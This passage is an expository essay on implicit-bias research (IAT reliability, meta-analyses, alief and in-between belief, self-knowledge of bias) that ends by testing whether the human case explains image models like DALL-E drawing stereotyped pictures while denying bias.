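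Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2004) raised the objection that matters most for Devine's distinction. They argued that the standard IAT partly measures associations that people know from their culture but don't share. Their "personalized" version replaced the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". If Olson and Fazio are right, someone could get a D of 0.50 on the science test largely by knowing the stereotype, and the score would be poor evidence of an attitude that the person hides or fails to notice.

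### A questionnaire and a rating task

Direct measures have their own weaknesses. One widely used questionnaire, the Attitudes Toward Blacks Scale, has 20 statements such as "Black and White people are inherently equal", and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 9. To answer, they have to understand a general claim, decide what they think of it and turn that into a number. This gives them time to consider the claim, as a researcher studying reflective endorsement would want, but also to work out which answer looks good.

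The affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and others introduced in 2005, is an indirect measure that doesn't use response speed. It relies on people mistaking a feeling about one thing for a feeling about another. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, used a version with faces. A Black or White man's face, a blank screen and a Chinese character appear in turn for 100 milliseconds each, and then a patterned mask covers the character. Participants who can't read Chinese rate how pleasant the character is on a four-point scale. The researchers warn them that the photos can influence their ratings and ask them not to let this happen.

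If people still rate the characters higher after White faces than after Black ones, the faces have influenced them against their intentions. In the first experiment, 75 students gave average ratings of 2.70 after White faces, 2.58 after Black faces and 2.81 after a plain grey square.

This version measures an attitude, which in psychology means a positive or negative evaluation, rather than a stereotype. Much of the research on how direct and indirect measures relate is also about attitudes. Liking a group less is different from associating it with a particular job, so results about one may not apply to the other.

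### How well the two kinds of test agree

Psychologists usually describe agreement between two tests with a correlation, which is 0 if people's scores on the two tests have no linear relation and 1 if they fall exactly on a rising straight line. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) pooled 126 studies in *A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test...* and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the IAT and self-report, so scores on one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

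Devine's model offers one explanation for such a low figure, but Hofmann and colleagues list five. People may not answer candidly, may be unable to introspect on what the IAT measures, or may retrieve different things from memory on the two occasions. The two tests may also differ in method, or they may measure unrelated things. The last explanation fits the data poorly, because the correlations rose when people answered the direct questions more spontaneously and when the two tests had more similar content. Differences like these accounted for about half of the variation between correlations.

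The topic makes a large difference too. In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) analysed thousands of tests taken on a public website to choose a new way to score the IAT, and they selected D. The table compares D with the older method. The last column estimates what the correlation would be without random error in either test.

| Topic | Older score | D | D, without random error |
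|---|---|---|---|
| Bush or Gore in the 2000 election | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Black and White people | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Men and women in science and the arts | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Young and old people | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On the election, the IAT and a few direct questions agreed closely. On gender and science, the closest of these topics to the stereotype of the male engineer, they agreed much less, even after the correction. Part of the disagreement depended on the scoring, since the table's first two columns are based on the same responses. Agreement with self-report was one of the criteria for choosing D, on the assumption that both tests partly measure the strength of an association. That is reasonable, but the agreement between D and self-report then can't be independent evidence that D is valid.

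### Giving both tests the same format

Besides random error, differences in content can make two tests give different results. A questionnaire about race usually contains general statements about groups and policies, while an indirect measure might use photographs of individuals. These differences are unrelated to whether a response is automatic. Payne and colleagues removed them by adding a second version of the affect misattribution procedure. Students saw the same faces and characters at the same speed and used the same scale, but they rated the faces and tried to ignore the characters, instead of the reverse. The two versions differed mainly in what people meant to express.

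The same 75 students also filled in two questionnaires about race. The correlations were:

| Tests compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One questionnaire with the other | 0.68 |
| Rating characters with rating faces | 0.64 |
| Rating faces with the two questionnaires | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Rating characters with the two questionnaires | 0.25 and 0.24 |

The important difference does not seem to be between direct and indirect measures. Face ratings and questionnaires are both direct, but the ratings agreed with the questionnaires no better than the indirect measure did. The ratings agreed far better with the indirect measure, which shared their format.

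A second experiment, with 48 students, used group names as well as faces. Indirect ratings with group names correlated at 0.65 with direct ratings of the same names but only 0.39 with direct ratings of faces. Two tests in the same format might also agree just because some people use the scale in a particular way. To check this, Payne and colleagues had other students take the direct and indirect tests for race and for beer versus water. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks. Ratings of race did not correlate significantly with ratings of drinks, even in the same format, so the shared format had apparently not created the agreement.

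These were small samples of students, and the true value behind the 0.64 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.77. Researchers also dispute whether the affect misattribution procedure is as indirect as it looks. Yoav Bar-Anan and Brian Nosek (2012) found that its effects were strongest among people who said afterwards that they had deliberately rated the faces. If many people rate the faces deliberately, the two versions agree partly because they are the same task.

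The last experiment is some evidence against this. Payne and colleagues told some of 71 students to be honest even if their views weren't politically correct, and warned the others to watch for racial bias in themselves. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.71 in the first group and 0.31 in the second. The warning changed how students rated the faces but had no detectable effect on how they rated the characters. It also didn't make the direct ratings more favourable to Black people on average. About a third of the students leaned towards Black faces on the indirect measure, and the warning moved students on both sides towards rating the faces equally.

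People edit their direct answers, and a gap between direct and indirect tests can remain even when their formats match. When the formats differ, the gap may come largely from that difference. Payne and colleagues compare two theories of the gap that format doesn't explain. In one, which they associate with Devine, indirect measures detect older attitudes that persist beneath newer ones. In the other, people have a single attitude and edit it when they answer directly. Low correlations between tests in different formats don't favour either theory.

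Other researchers have used statistical models to separate attitudes from the effects of the methods used to measure them. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* tested 287 people on up to seven topics and found that a model with two related attitudes per topic, one for the IAT and one for self-report, fitted the data better than a model with one. Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the IAT, reanalysed other data on his blog, Replication Index. He estimates that the underlying correlation between the two measures is 0.91 for politics, which suggests that they capture largely the same attitude, and roughly 0.66 to 0.69 for race.

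Tests of image models have the same problem, but worse. When Liu and colleagues asked Janus for the gender of an occupation, it could answer "unknown", but a clear picture of a person seldom leaves the gender unknown. The gap between its words and pictures could partly reflect this difference in options, whatever the model has learned about men, women and jobs. Comparing raw percentages is also risky. In Payne's first experiment, the gap between White and Black faces was larger on the direct ratings (0.33 points) than on the indirect ones (0.12). Payne and colleagues don't conclude that the students were more biased when asked openly, because a rating of a face and a rating of an ambiguous character don't mean the same thing.

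### How stable one person's score is

A test can't agree well with other measures if the same person's score changes a lot each time they take it. Greenwald and Lai averaged 58 estimates of the correlation between people's first and repeat scores on the same IAT and got 0.50. The figure was 0.52 for the affect misattribution procedure and only 0.26 for evaluative priming, another common indirect measure.

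The IAT is more consistent within a single sitting, at 0.80. Very roughly, 50% of the variation in scores comes from something that lasts between sittings, 30% from something specific to one sitting, and 20% from noise. The lasting part may not all be bias, since it can include test-taking habits.

Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues accept that a retest correlation of 0.50 is too low to diagnose an individual. They consider it adequate for comparing groups or studying correlations, and recommend repeating the test if individual scores matter, as doctors do with blood pressure. They cite data in which the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of 0.89.

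Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated how uncertain individual scores are on six indirect measures by repeatedly resampling each person's trials, using data from thousands of people. On the race IAT, a score of 0.35, which the website Project Implicit described as a moderate bias before it changed its feedback, had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. A score of 0, supposedly no bias, had an interval from −0.38 to 0.38. The IAT was still the best of the six at identifying people whose scores clearly differed from neutral.

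Even those intervals are too narrow for judging a lasting trait, because they cover only the noise within one sitting. The usual formula for the error in a single score multiplies the standard deviation of scores across people by √(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. If the standard deviation is 0.4 and r is 0.50, the error is 0.28, and a 95% interval extends about 0.55 either side of the score. For the invented person with a D of 0.50, that interval includes zero, so they might have no lasting association.

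### Predicting what people do

If indirect measures reveal something that questionnaires miss, they should help to predict behaviour. Three large meta-analyses have addressed this.

The first, *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009), covered 184 samples and 14,900 people, on topics from consumer choices to race. The IAT's average correlation with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses was 0.27. Self-report did better overall, at 0.36, but less well on socially sensitive topics. In 32 samples about behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted better than self-report.

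Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity and came to a conclusion much less favourable to the IAT. They sorted outcomes into six kinds, including how people treated someone in person, which policies they preferred and how their brains responded. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was about 0.15, and it predicted them no better than simple direct questions did. The two teams disagreed partly about which studies and outcomes to include.

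Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, analysed far more data, from 217 research reports and 36,071 people. When they included both measures in one statistical model, the IAT and self-report each improved the prediction of behaviour beyond what the other provided. The standardised effects were small, at 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for self-report. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on the IAT, with the same self-report, would on average score 0.14 standard deviations higher on the measure of behaviour.

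Results varied widely around these averages. Some studies paired a test with a clearly related behaviour, such as implicitly identifying with science and planning to take mathematics classes, while others paired measures with little apparent connection, such as racial attitudes and tobacco use. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies with well-matched measures and other good design features, and 0.02 in six studies that lacked those features. These 19 studies are a small part of a very large literature. Kurdi and colleagues also found that most studies had far too few participants.

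Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT's correlations with behaviour did not depend on how controllable the behaviour was, or on how aware people were of what the study was about. This is hard to explain with theories like Devine's, because if the IAT measures automatic associations, it should best predict behaviour that people can't easily control, such as how close they sit to someone.

A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, which is too little to be useful for judging one person. Defenders of the IAT reply that small effects can matter when they affect many people or recur often in one person's life. That is true in principle, but only if the association causes the behaviour, which a correlation can't establish.

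Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing whether automatic associations cause behaviour. They pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers had tried to change scores on indirect measures. Many procedures changed the scores, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and most studies tested only a single short session. The procedures generally had trivial effects on behaviour, and changes in the scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. Perhaps the associations barely affect behaviour, or perhaps the procedures changed how people performed on the test without changing the associations much. Either way, researchers can't assume that a lower IAT score means less discrimination.

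### The bias of crowds

Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 that psychologists had been wrong to look for bias mainly in individuals. They noted that one person's score changes a lot between sittings and only weakly predicts that person's behaviour, while the average score of a county or country barely changes and correlates with inequalities. For example, Jacob Orchard and Joseph Price (2017) found larger gaps in health between Black and White infants in US counties with more racial bias.

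Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg explain this by treating bias mainly as a feature of situations. In their view, an indirect measure reflects the associations most accessible to a person at the time, which depend largely on the person's surroundings. Someone who has just walked through a segregated city or watched the local news will have different associations in mind from someone who hasn't. A city's average score stays much the same because the city itself changes little, even as individuals come and go. Payne and colleagues compare bias to a stadium wave, which spectators create by standing and sitting in turn and which isn't a property of any one spectator.

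Granados Samayoa and Fazio (2017) replied in *Who Starts the Wave?* that the individual's role still matters. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers (2020) replied that a noisy measure of individuals would also produce stable averages, because random errors cancel out when many scores are averaged. If where people live explained only 1% of the variation in their scores, and the rest were individual differences or noise, averages over 1,000 people per county would still have a reliability of 1 / (1 + 99/1,000), or 0.91. County averages can therefore be very stable even if the situation hardly affects any one person's score.

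Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues agree with Connor and Evers. They point out that retest correlations over the longest intervals are about the same as those over a day or two. If scores simply followed people's changing circumstances, we'd expect the correlation to keep falling over time. But most people's circumstances don't change much from month to month, so a stable score can come from a stable environment as well as from a lasting trait. It is hard to separate the two without following people who move or whose surroundings change.

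The arithmetic shows that stable averages don't establish the situational view, but the view could still be right. Part of each score seems specific to the test session, and Kunda and Spencer's work on goals suggests that context affects which stereotypes people activate. A gap between someone's IAT score and their stated opinion may therefore partly reflect where they were and what they were doing on the day of the test.

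### Three meanings of "implicit"

Suppose the person with a D of 0.50 says that men are no better at science than women. Many psychologists would say this person has an implicit stereotype, but they could mean any of three things by that.

Researchers who call an association "implicit" might mean that it is unconscious. The term came from research on memory, where people's performance can show the effect of an experience they can't recall. In 1995, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji similarly defined implicit attitudes and stereotypes as traces of past experience that people can't identify correctly by introspection. But an IAT doesn't test whether people are aware of their associations. Granados Samayoa and Fazio point out that someone who finds it harder to pair a group with pleasant words may know that they have negative associations with it. People can often predict their own scores. To show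 that an association is unconscious, researchers would have to ask people about it and find that they didn't know they had it.

They might instead mean that the association is automatic, as Jan De Houwer and colleagues (2009) recommended. A response can be automatic in several ways, such as being fast, unintended or hard to stop, and it can have one of these properties without the others. The affect misattribution procedure tests one of them fairly directly, because people are trying not to be influenced by the faces. With the IAT, researchers have to argue separately that the difference in speed is automatic in a particular sense.

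Or researchers who call a stereotype "implicit" might only mean that they measured it indirectly. Greenwald and Banaji switched to this definition in 2017, and Greenwald and Lai also favour it. It lets researchers agree on whether a test asks for an opinion even if they disagree about the mind. But the word then describes only the method, so the person's D of 0.50 is implicit by definition, whether or not they could have noticed or controlled it.

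Gawronski (2019) traces some of the confusion to the tests' different origins. Evaluative priming came from the idea that seeing something can automatically activate an attitude towards it, and the IAT came from research on implicit memory. Ranganath, Smith and Nosek (2008) warned against equating "direct" with "controlled" and "indirect" with "automatic". Someone can answer a direct question with a gut reaction, and deliberate strategy can affect an indirect measure.

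Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, concluded that the word "implicit" does more harm than good in attitude research and recommended dropping it. They found that researchers also use it to mean that attitudes are made of simple associations rather than beliefs that can be true or false. Cummins and Hussey similarly think that the term "implicit measures" is probably a case of the jingle fallacy, in which people assume that several tests measure the same thing because they share a name. Scores on the tests correlate weakly at best, and more precise scores would not reveal what each test measures.

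The recommendation has had limited effect. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* (2025) still describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who have them. *Implicit association tests for all* (2026) introduces the IAT by discussing influences outside awareness. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) keeps the term "implicit bias" but uses it to mean a pattern of responding that is shaped by a person's history and may or may not affect discrimination, rather than something hidden in the mind.

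A 2026 article on prejudice in medicine, *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"*, argues that the problems with the IAT are a reason to improve the measures, not to doubt that implicit bias exists. This response is fair only if other evidence supports the concept. Some evidence does support automatic stereotyping, including the errors people make in Payne's weapon task, but it supports the second meaning of "implicit" much better than the first.

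Even without settling the terminology, researchers can make better comparisons by matching the content and format of their direct and indirect measures, as Payne and colleagues did. *Blind spots of psychotherapists?* (2026) reports that researchers studying the stigma of mental illness still often don't match them.

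## When a stated view counts as a person's own

A questionnaire records what people are willing to say. Suppose the person who got a D of 0.50 on the science test says, "I don't believe men are better at science," and means it. Philosophers disagree about whether saying this sincerely is enough for the person to believe it when some of their quick reactions seem to fit the opposite belief. They also disagree about what those reactions are, if they aren't beliefs.

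### Glass floors, fudge and alief

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) starts with people whose reactions conflict with what they plainly know. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. They may still feel dizzy and hang back. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people who had just eaten fudge were reluctant to eat more of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. Gendler once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

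Gendler thinks it is clear what people believe in these cases. They will say the walkway is safe, bet on it, reason from it and generally behave as if it is. She calls the other state "alief". An alief is a cluster of associations, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, set off by something in a person's surroundings or thoughts. Beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence, but aliefs depend on associations built up through experience.

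Another of Rozin's experiments shows the difference. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one as table sugar and the other as *not* sodium cyanide and *not* poison. They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, although they had no reason to believe, or even imagine, that it held cyanide. The mention of poison seems to have been enough to put them off, even with "not" in front of it.

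On Gendler's account, a person who says they reject the science stereotype does reject it, provided they would also bet and reason as if it were false. Their quick reaction is an alief rather than a belief. Gendler still thinks something has gone wrong in such a person, because their habits and beliefs ought to fit together.

In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) objects that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of these cases. Someone might refuse the fudge, for example, because they expect it to make them feel sick and want to avoid that. This explanation works less well for the wallet, since Gendler knew it was in another state and rummaging served no desire of hers. Albahari (2014) argues that alief is real but explains less than Gendler claims.

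Alief may also fit stereotypes poorly. The thought that engineers are men may come with no strong feeling or urge to act. Gendler allows for aliefs that lack one of the usual ingredients, but without both feeling and action, an alief is hard to tell apart from a plain association. Some of her evidence has also weakened since she wrote. She relied on experiments by John Bargh and colleagues in which people walked more slowly after reading words connected with old age, and she considered the general phenomenon proven "beyond any reasonable doubt". Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) failed to reproduce the slower walking when they timed people with sensors. Her Skywalk and fudge examples don't depend on that result, but her larger claim, that alief governs much of everyday behaviour, partly does.

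### Juliet and the closed bridge

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, sets a stricter standard for belief. He thinks that believing something means having a broad pattern of dispositions that fit it, including what one would say, do, feel and conclude. His best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when another student does. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in an in-between state, where it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

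*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* also gives an example that doesn't involve prejudice. Ben learns from an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and realises at once that he needs another route. But he drives towards the bridge the next day, and again the day after. He forgets to allow extra time. He even talks his spouse into collecting the dry cleaning, although his new route would take him past the cleaner's. So the email has changed neither his driving habits nor his planning.

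Juliet and Ben conflict more with what they say they believe than the visitors to the Skywalk, who only shudder. Gendler's description seems right for the shudder, since nearly everything else about the visitors fits the belief that the floor is safe. But if someone's unreflective judgements of people consistently go against what she says, then "she believes in equality" leaves out a lot. The two accounts disagree mainly over how much of this conflict there can be before a person no longer counts as holding the belief.

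Philosophers called intellectualists think that Juliet's considered judgement settles what she believes. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues for tying belief to action instead. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends his demanding standard partly on practical grounds, for example that it encourages people to examine how they live. That is a good reason to care about Juliet's behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that intellectualists are wrong about her beliefs, since both sides can agree on everything she says, does and feels.

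A reader raised a better objection in the comments on *Two roles for belief attribution* (2017), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog. If a single half-formed state lay behind everything Juliet does, it would be strange for her to defend equality so vehemently and then act so clearly against it. Two conflicting states would explain this more easily. Schwitzgebel could reply that "in between" describes the overall pattern and leaves its causes open. But then a psychologist who wants to know when Juliet will act on her principles can't learn that from the label.

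### Could the bias itself be a belief?

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, derives a test from the usual view that implicit biases are associations. If they are, new experiences, such as repeatedly seeing the group paired with something pleasant, should change them, but rational argument should not.

Mandelbaum discusses an experiment by Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2009) in which students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more Black professors. Among students who had reason to think carefully about the text, the strong arguments changed IAT scores more than the weak ones. Both texts linked Black professors with a favourable message, so mere pairing doesn't easily explain the difference. Mandelbaum concludes that implicit biases have the structure of claims, and he treats them as unconscious beliefs. On this view, a person who says "I don't believe that"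 may be sincerely reporting one belief while unaware of another that contradicts it.

Beliefs should also change when people learn that what they were told no longer holds, and here the evidence gives Mandelbaum less support. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) taught people to prefer one of two fictional groups. Asking people to suppose that one group was good and the other bad was enough to produce a preference on the IAT, which fits Mandelbaum's view. But when the researchers then said that the groups' characters had been swapped, people's stated preferences changed to match, while their IAT preferences largely didn't.

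In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Neil Levy tries to accommodate both kinds of result by describing implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements". Like beliefs, they represent the world as being a certain way, but they feature in only some of the inferences that beliefs do. They respond to some evidence but not to other evidence, and they also change in response to things that aren't evidence. Levy's "endorsement" is nearly the opposite of reflective endorsement, because a person can have a patchy endorsement of a claim they have considered and rejected.

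Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, replies that ordinary beliefs are patchy too. If patchy endorsements are a separate kind of state, every implicit attitude should respond to evidence less than even the least responsive belief does. Stammers argues that no such gap exists. Many implicit attitudes respond to evidence, and many people have beliefs, such as those about their own driving, that hardly respond to it. This is a serious problem for Levy's claim to have found a new kind of state, though his description of how implicit attitudes behave could still be accurate.

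These philosophers can all agree that people like Juliet accept a claim on reflection. Gendler would call that acceptance Juliet's belief, Schwitzgebel would call it a judgement that falls short of full belief, and Mandelbaum would call it one of two contradictory beliefs. We therefore don't need to decide who is right about the word "belief" before asking whether someone endorses a view.

### Wrong about causes, better about reactions

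People might also be mistaken about themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

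Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and offer a plausible theory instead. The stockings are an imperfect example, because shoppers who looked from left to right and kept the last pair might reasonably not think of position as their reason. But the broader result matters for prejudice. An employer who says "The stereotype didn't affect my decision" is making a claim about causes, which is the kind of claim the shoppers got wrong. The study gives much less reason to doubt the employer who says "I don't believe the stereotype", because that is a claim about what they think. The same employer could be right about what they believe and wrong about what affected their decision.

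Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested whether people know their own automatic reactions. Participants looked at pictures of five pairs of social groups, such as Black and White people, predicted their IAT score for each pair, and then took the five tests. The predictions were surprisingly accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating each person's five predictions with their five scores, so people did well if they knew which of their biases were stronger, even if they underestimated all of them.

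Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 exact replications. The average correlation within a person was 0.44, or 0.56 after a statistical correction. The corrected figure was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 replications, so they don't show how well other teams could reproduce the result.

The same group found something similar for gender stereotypes, including the one that links men with mathematics and women with language. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022), 86 people predicted their scores on five tests, and their predictions correlated with their actual scores at 0.63 on average. But the predictions of a randomly chosen other participant did almost as well, at 0.56. For each participant, some tests ran in the stereotypical direction and the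 rest in the opposite one, so anyone who knew the common stereotypes could get much of the pattern right. That knowledge didn't fully explain the accuracy of people's predictions, because their own predictions did better than other people's in all 1,000 random pairings.

People were much worse at comparing themselves with others. Across participants, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.24. Someone might know that they link men with mathematics more strongly than with sport, and still wrongly think they are less biased than most people. This helps to explain why people are often surprised by their IAT results even though they can predict the pattern, a finding that Goedderz (2023) discusses.

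The accurate predictions could have come from looking inward or from a good guess. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) removed the usual basis for guessing by creating new attitudes in the laboratory. They pushed people's implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that nobody could correctly predict one from the other. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 people. On average, people wrongly predicted that their implicit attitude would match their explicit one. The standardised effect relating predictions to scores was 0.35 among people whose two attitudes pointed the same way, but only 0.06 among those whose attitudes conflicted.

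This counts against the idea that people can introspect on their biases, since people with conflicting attitudes are the ones who would need to. But an attitude formed during an experiment may be harder to notice than a stereotype that someone has had decades to catch themselves using. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, also found some evidence for introspection. They exposed people subliminally to an unfamiliar stimulus either 30 times or not at all, and only the exposed group accurately predicted their implicit reaction to it. That study had 204 participants, which is small compared with the eight large experiments that point the other way. Inference currently looks like the better explanation for most of the accuracy.

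Where people's self-knowledge comes from may not matter much for judging whether they mean what they say. In the gender study, people's ordinary ratings of the stereotypes also correlated with their IAT scores, at 0.52. Once Rahmani Azad and colleagues accounted for people's predictions, the ratings explained almost nothing more about the scores. People seem to treat "how will I react?" and "what do I think?" as different questions. Someone who answers "I'll probably be quicker to link men with maths, but I don't think they're better at it" isn't contradicting themselves.

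### Four marks of endorsement

A person endorses a view they state when they hold it over time, let it guide what they later do, revise it in response to reasons, and correct themselves when someone points out a lapse. Each of these is a matter of degree.

Persistence is the easiest to test, by asking again later and in different words. In the gender study, people's ratings at the start strongly predicted their ratings at the end (0.67), although the ratings shifted slightly towards their IAT scores. But both sets of ratings came from a single session, and people rated how strongly they associated traits with men or women, not whether they approved of the association. Persistence also proves little by itself, because people can repeat a slogan for years without thinking about it.

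Conduct is better evidence of what a person believes when the person has something to lose. Gendler discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's example of a man who goes out of his way to avoid walking under ladders, but walks straight under one when he is about to miss a train. Price called this a half-belief. Similarly, we learn more about a manager's view of women engineers from whom the manager puts in charge of an important project than from a remark at lunch. The more the manager's unguarded behaviour conflicts with the view they state, the more the manager resembles Juliet.

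A view responds to reasons if the person can defend it, draw conclusions from it and say what would change their mind. For example, someone who rejects the idea that men make better engineers should see that a man's application needs checking as carefully as a woman's. The person doesn't need to know where the view came from. Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that people are often wrong about what causes their judgments, but someone who picked up a belief in equality from their parents can still have good reasons for it now.

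The people in Monteith's studies who learned from their own lapses showed the fourth mark. It is harder to interpret when someone doesn't correct themselves, because they may not have noticed the lapse. Hahn and Bertram Gawronski (2019) found that people became more willing to acknowledge bias after predicting their IAT scores, but not after just taking the tests. Predicting seems to have had this effect because it made people pay attention to their reactions. So a failure to correct is evidence against endorsement mainly when the person has recognised the lapse and carries on anyway.

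A person can show some of these marks but not others. Ben corrects himself every time he sees the closed bridge and then drives towards it again the next morning, but nobody would conclude that he secretly thinks it is open.

### Saying what others expect

People also reject stereotypes because they know they are supposed to. Psychologists call this self-presentation, and it can use exactly the same words as a sincere rejection. Harold Sigall and Richard Page (1971) tried to get past it by connecting White students to a fake machine and telling them it could detect their true feelings. These students described Black Americans less favourably than students who answered without the machine.

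People can present themselves favorably in subtler ways than giving a false answer. In *Awareness and Calibration*, Goedderz and Hahn (2024) had people predict their IAT scores for foods and for social groups. They predicted the pattern of their scores about equally well for both. But they tended to call a bias against a group "mild" when its score was as large as the food scores they called "moderate" or "strong". They apparently knew which biases they had and chose gentler words for them.

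Wanting to make a good impression doesn't make a view insincere, since someone can believe in equality and also enjoy approval for saying so. The test is whether they keep the view when the approval disappears. Forscher and Devine describe people who fail this test by relaxing once nobody is watching. Anonymous questionnaires are a weak version of the test, and a stronger version would change what the audience wants to hear. If a man tells his colleagues that women are equally good engineers and tells his friends the opposite, he is saying at least one of those things to please his audience, and we would have to look at whom he hires to guess which.

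## The argument from people to models and what it predicts

Wodziński and colleagues' comparison between DALL-E and human cognition explains the puzzle captions only if several things are true of the system. Written out, the argument from people to models has four premises:

1. The pictures and the denial conflict.
2. One system produces both.
3. A learned association produces the pictures, and a corrective process produces the denial.
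4. The denial states a standard that the system applies to its own output when it can.

If all four are true, the system resembles the low-prejudice students in Devine's theory, who learned a stereotype early, rejected it later and had to hold it back. The corrective process needn't remove the association. *Toleration and prejudice‐reduction* describes the justification–suppression model of prejudice, in which values and social norms stop people from expressing a dislike that remains as strong as before.

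*Elementary school students' motivations for responding without prejudice* points out that regulating prejudice takes energy, so people need a motive to do it. The premise about a standard gives the model a counterpart to that motive. Without it, the argument would cover cases that nobody would call conflicted. For example, a company might publish a diversity statement and run adverts that show only men. The statement is a standard only if someone there checks the adverts against it and sometimes changes them.

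### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that models and people both give stereotyped responses when they aren't asked for an opinion and reject the stereotypes when they are. This could be true even if the causes had nothing in common.

A stronger conclusion is that people and image models share a functional organisation. Each system would need one part that shapes the output by default, as an automatic association does, and another that controls the output by comparing it with a standard and changing it. The parts could be made of anything, and the system wouldn't need to feel guilt. But counting pictures can't establish this, because it doesn't show what happens when someone interferes with one of the parts.

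The strongest conclusion the argument could reach is that models have the same kinds of mental state as people, so that a system really believes women are equally good engineers. Even for people, such a belief can be hard to establish. Philosophers disagree about whether Juliet believes in racial equality, though nobody doubts that she has beliefs. Intuitions about which response is the "real" one may not help either. *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* suggests that people see their own negative automatic attitudes as less authentic than their controlled ones, but may judge other people the opposite way. Given the same evidence about a model, a developer could similarly take the denial as the system's real view while a critic takes the pictures.

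Research on people has a related ambiguity. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* raises the question of whether "implicit bias" means an association, the process that activates it or the discrimination that results. A skew in a set of pictures is closest to the discrimination, and researchers have to infer the association and the process from it.

### Which denials the pictures contradict

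Ferreira (2025) points out in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* that a prompt never specifies everything in a picture. A system asked for an engineer therefore usually has to draw someone with an apparent sex and age. Drawing a man doesn't assert that engineers are men, just as a novelist doesn't assert it by making one engineer in a story a man.

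Whether a large set of pictures conflicts with a denial depends on what the denial claims. Suppose a system draws 1,000 engineers and 990 are men. This contradicts "I draw engineers without favouring men", but not "women can be good engineers", which is about ability, or "nobody should assume that an engineer is a man", which is about how to treat people. The premise that the pictures and the denial conflict is therefore true only of denials about the system's own output, and there are few recorded examples of those.

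Small samples can also mislead. ChatGPT's ten pictures of project managers all showed men. A system that drew men half the time would produce ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, so the pictures are good evidence against an even split. But a system that drew men 85% of the time would do it about one time in five, so ten pictures can't show whether a system exaggerates an imbalance of that size.

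For some prompts, there is no right answer to compare the pictures with. Ferreira's example is a technology conference, where the mix of people would differ between Silicon Valley and Nairobi, so no particular mix is accurate unless the prompt specifies the place and time. But who gets which role can still follow a pattern. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short scenes about judges, pastors, rappers and poets, and then illustrate them with DALL-E 3. All 20 judges were white men, although 12 of the 20 pictures had women in the background. A statement from the system that most of its courtroom pictures include women would have been true, but a denial that it favours men as judges would have been false.

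### An occupation that is 15% female

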